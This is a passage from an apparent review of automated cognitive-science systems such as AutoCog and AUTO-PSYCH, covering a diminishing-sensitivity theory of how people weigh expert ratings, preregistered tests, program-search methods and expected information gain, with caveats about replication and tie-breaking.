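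The theory also predicted the choices of participants in the older study, Hilbig and Moshagen (2014), better than the three rules did. Its error was 0.038, compared with 0.054 for weighted-additive choice, 0.076 for take-the-best and 0.078 for tallying. This is a useful check because AutoCog had not collected those data. But the predictions were typically off by about 19 points, roughly twice as much as in AutoCog's own experiments, so the error of 0.0097 in those experiments overstates how well the theory predicts data from elsewhere.

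Before AutoCog, Centaur's developers had found a similar rule with scientific regret minimisation, and so had Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) in *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*. AutoCog's developers point out that their language model could not have copied either result, because its training data ended in January 2025, before both appeared. But the underlying idea is older. Rmus and colleagues note that Parpart and colleagues had already described such heuristics in 2018 as extreme cases on a continuum. It is still encouraging that three methods reached similar rules, but some of the agreement could come from drawing on the same literature.

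### Diminishing sensitivity to ratings

In the second run, AutoCog could use ratings on longer scales, such as 0 to 5. It started with take-the-best and tallying, which both ignore the size of differences in ratings, and had discarded both by the end of the second cycle. After five cycles, the surviving theories had an average error of 0.018, compared with 0.138 for the starting pair. Much of this improvement probably came from using the size of the ratings.

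The theory that the researchers named the winner says that an extra point matters less when the rating is already high. It gives a rating of x a value of

(x + s)^α − s^α,

then multiplies the value by the expert's reliability and adds up the results. If α is 0.5 and s is 1, raising a rating from 0 to 1 adds 0.41, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.21. With α at 1, every extra point counts equally and the theory reduces to weighted-additive choice.

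In the other surviving theory, people treat each rating as either good enough or not, depending on a personal threshold. Both theories had an average error of 0.0180, so Jagadish and colleagues broke the tie by looking at plots of the predictions. They chose diminishing sensitivity because it predicted a nearly even split for 20% of the pairs, compared with 54% for the threshold theory.

The plots may not have been a fair test of the threshold idea. The program that implements it draws each simulated person's threshold from 0 to 10, whatever the rating scale. In an experiment with ratings up to 5, about half of the simulated people would have thresholds above every rating and would have to guess, which pushes the predictions toward an even split. Keeping thresholds within the scale might have removed much of the problem.

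### Three preregistered tests

The researchers then designed two new experiments and published their predictions and planned analysis in advance. Fifty people took part in the first test below, and another 100 in the other two.

| Test | What diminishing sensitivity predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with older rules | Where the theories disagree, people choose its option more than half the time | 63% against weighted-additive choice, 68% against tallying, 63% against take-the-best |
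| Low step or high step | People prefer an extra point low on the scale to an extra point high on the scale | 58% chose the low one (95% interval 54% to 62%) |
| The same pair moved up the scale | A preference weakens when all the ratings rise equally | 77.4% before and 74.5% after |

In the second test, one product might have ratings of 1, 4, 2 and 2 and the other 0, 5, 2 and 2. The first product is one point ahead on the first expert's rating, and the second product is one point ahead on the second expert's. If every point counts equally, only the reliability of those two experts should matter. The test is therefore fair only if the difference between 0 and 1 comes from the more reliable expert as often as from the less reliable one.

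The third test doesn't need this balance, because it compares each pair with a shifted copy of itself. People might choose between 2, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 2, 1, 1, and later between 5, 3, 4, 4 and 3, 5, 4, 4. This test also gave the weakest result. The share choosing the target product fell by 0.029 (95% interval −0.003 to 0.061). The result passed the one-sided test the researchers had announced (p = 0.036), but the interval includes zero.

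Together, the tests are fairly good evidence against the three older rules and moderate evidence for diminishing sensitivity. They did not include the threshold theory, which had tied with the winner. If most people's thresholds are low, that theory also predicts that a step from 0 to 1 matters more than a step from 4 to 5.

### How much of this was a discovery

Jagadish and colleagues call the result a new and confirmed fact about how people decide. They say it echoes prospect theory, in which each extra dollar also matters less than the one before. They also mention multi-attribute utility theory, a long-established approach in which value need not rise in proportion to a rating. The new finding is that people seem to treat expert ratings this way even when the experimenter states how reliable each expert is. That could be a useful entry in a catalogue, though it is a modest extension of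 a familiar idea.

People also chose in advance the task, what AutoCog could vary in an experiment, the inputs and outputs of a theory, and the two starting theories. They widened the ratings from two values to a scale, without which AutoCog could not have found diminishing sensitivity. It still could not find effects of time pressure or question wording, because its experiments don't vary either. Within these limits, AutoCog designed the experiments and wrote the theories without help. This made it more autonomous than the anomaly search, in which people sorted the results and planned the follow-up experiment.

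AutoCog finds regularities and does not label them as errors. The experiments did contain a norm. At the end, participants saw a score based on a Bayesian benchmark, in which each expert contributes

(A's rating − B's rating) × log(reliability / (1 − reliability)).

This benchmark gives a 90% expert about 5.4 times the weight of a 60% expert. Weighted-additive choice gives the 90% expert only 1.5 times the weight, so it relies too little on the best expert. A person with a γ of about 4 would weigh these two experts almost as the benchmark does. AutoCog did not use the benchmark to judge its theories, but a catalogue could use it to turn γ into a measure of error.

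The same step is harder for diminishing sensitivity. The benchmark counts every extra point equally, so anyone who gives less weight to points high on the scale departs from it. But participants were told only how often each expert's rating indicates the true quality. They had no reason to think that the gap between 4 and 5 is as informative about quality as the gap between 0 and 1, so a person who treats the gaps differently may not be making a mistake.

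### Searching for programs in existing data

AutoCog builds on methods that search for theories to explain a fixed set of participants' choices. One such method, GeCCo, by Rmus and colleagues, gives a language model a task description, some participants' choices and a template, and has it write three theories as programs. GeCCo then fits each program to other participants' choices, reports to the language model which one did best, and repeats this ten times.

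On Hilbig and Moshagen's data, the best program weighted each expert by reliability, multiplied by a discount factor once for every expert ranked higher. With reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and a factor of 0.5, the weights are 0.9, 0.4, 0.175 and 0.075, so the program makes the same choices as take-the-best. With a factor of 1, it makes the same choices as the weighted-additive strategy. The program fitted the data better than the original study's best model, which needed four parameters to cover the same range of strategies.

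In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) adapted FunSearch, a program-search tool. FunSearch keeps several populations of programs, has a language model write variations on them, scores the results by running them, and occasionally moves good programs from one population to another (*Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, 2026). On data from three species learning which options bring rewards, their version found programs that predicted behaviour better than the best hand-made models. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes DataDIVER, another system of this kind.

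These methods are cheaper than AutoCog because they need no new participants, but they can't create a choice that would distinguish two theories if the data don't already include one. They also need safeguards against faulty programs. In GeCCo, each program calculates its own fit, so a program that mistakenly gave both options a probability of 80% would appear to fit extremely well. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some of GeCCo's models broke validity rules, and compares its own method only with the valid ones. AutoCog's programs can't inflate their fit in this way because they have to produce simulated choices. However, its developers acknowledge that nothing checks whether a program matches its description in words.

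### Choosing informative experiments

AutoCog relies on a language model to think of experiments that separate two theories. Statisticians have a more general measure, expected information gain. For a possible question c,

EIG(c) = H(M) − Σ P(r | c) × H(M | r, c),

where H(M) is the current uncertainty about which theory is right, r is a possible answer, and H(M | r, c) is the uncertainty left after that answer.

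Suppose two theories are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If one predicts that 90% of people will choose A and the other predicts 10%, a single answer reduces the uncertainty by 0.53 bits on average. If they predict 60% and 50%, the average reduction is only 0.007 bits, so the first question is more than 70 times as informative. *ATLAS* (2026) uses the related idea of picking experiments on which several learned models disagree. It identified two simulated learning algorithms with about a tenth as many experiments as when they were chosen at random. These tests involved only simulated learners, but the same reduction with real participants would save time and money.

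### A second automated laboratory

Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built AUTO-PSYCH, another system that recruits participants and revises theories on its own. It appeared at about the same time as AutoCog, and both teams believe theirs was first. AUTO-PSYCH asks participants which of two sequences of coin flips looks more random, a judgment closely related to the gambler's fallacy. It starts with four theories from the literature and uses expected information gain to choose which pairs of sequences to show.

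Prystawski and colleagues ran the full process three times, with three rounds of 40 participants in each run. On the combined data, the best theory captured 83% of the predictable variation, compared with about 70% for the best starting theory. The system achieved this gain in predictive completeness with a few hours of data collection.

The three runs produced different explanations, however. In the first run's theory, people compare a sequence with a mental picture of a typical random one, judging how many heads it has and how often it alternates. In the second run's two theories, people add up evidence of randomness from the flips, but discount it for sequences far from such a picture. In the third run's theory, people estimate whether a fair coin or a more regular process produced the sequence, and become suspicious if heads and tails are too evenly balanced. The winning theories' predictions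 typically differed by less than 10 percentage points. An AI system that wrote a catalogue entry after one run could therefore predict people's judgments well and still record an explanation that another run would not produce.

AutoCog had only one human run for each version of the task, and no independent replication seems to have appeared yet. The closest follow-up is *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, which ran AutoCog for 25 cycles with Centaur in place of people and then checked the resulting theories against AutoCog's human data. *Can we automatize scientific discovery in the cognitive sciences?* (Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, 2026) had proposed doing most of the search with simulated participants and saving human participants for confirmation.

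Outside comment on AutoCog has been brief. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) credits both systems with judging theories by how well they predict, not by a language model's opinion, but notes that each has worked on only one kind of task. This praise is slightly too generous to AutoCog, because a language model reads the scores and decides which theory to replace.

*The More You Automate the Less You See* (2025) tested two other automated research systems and found several faults, of varying severity, that are easy to overlook. One risk it examined is choosing among results after seeing them. AutoCog's developers did this when they broke the tie between the final theories, although they then tested their choice on new people. The 2025 paper also recommends inspecting a system's logs and code as well as the papers it produces, and AutoCog records every proposal and decision.

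Prystawski and colleagues also warn that theories could become more alike if the same few language models propose them all. AutoCog and AUTO-PSYCH both used Gemini 3.1 Pro, so if they agreed about a bias, that would be weaker evidence than agreement between two research groups working separately.
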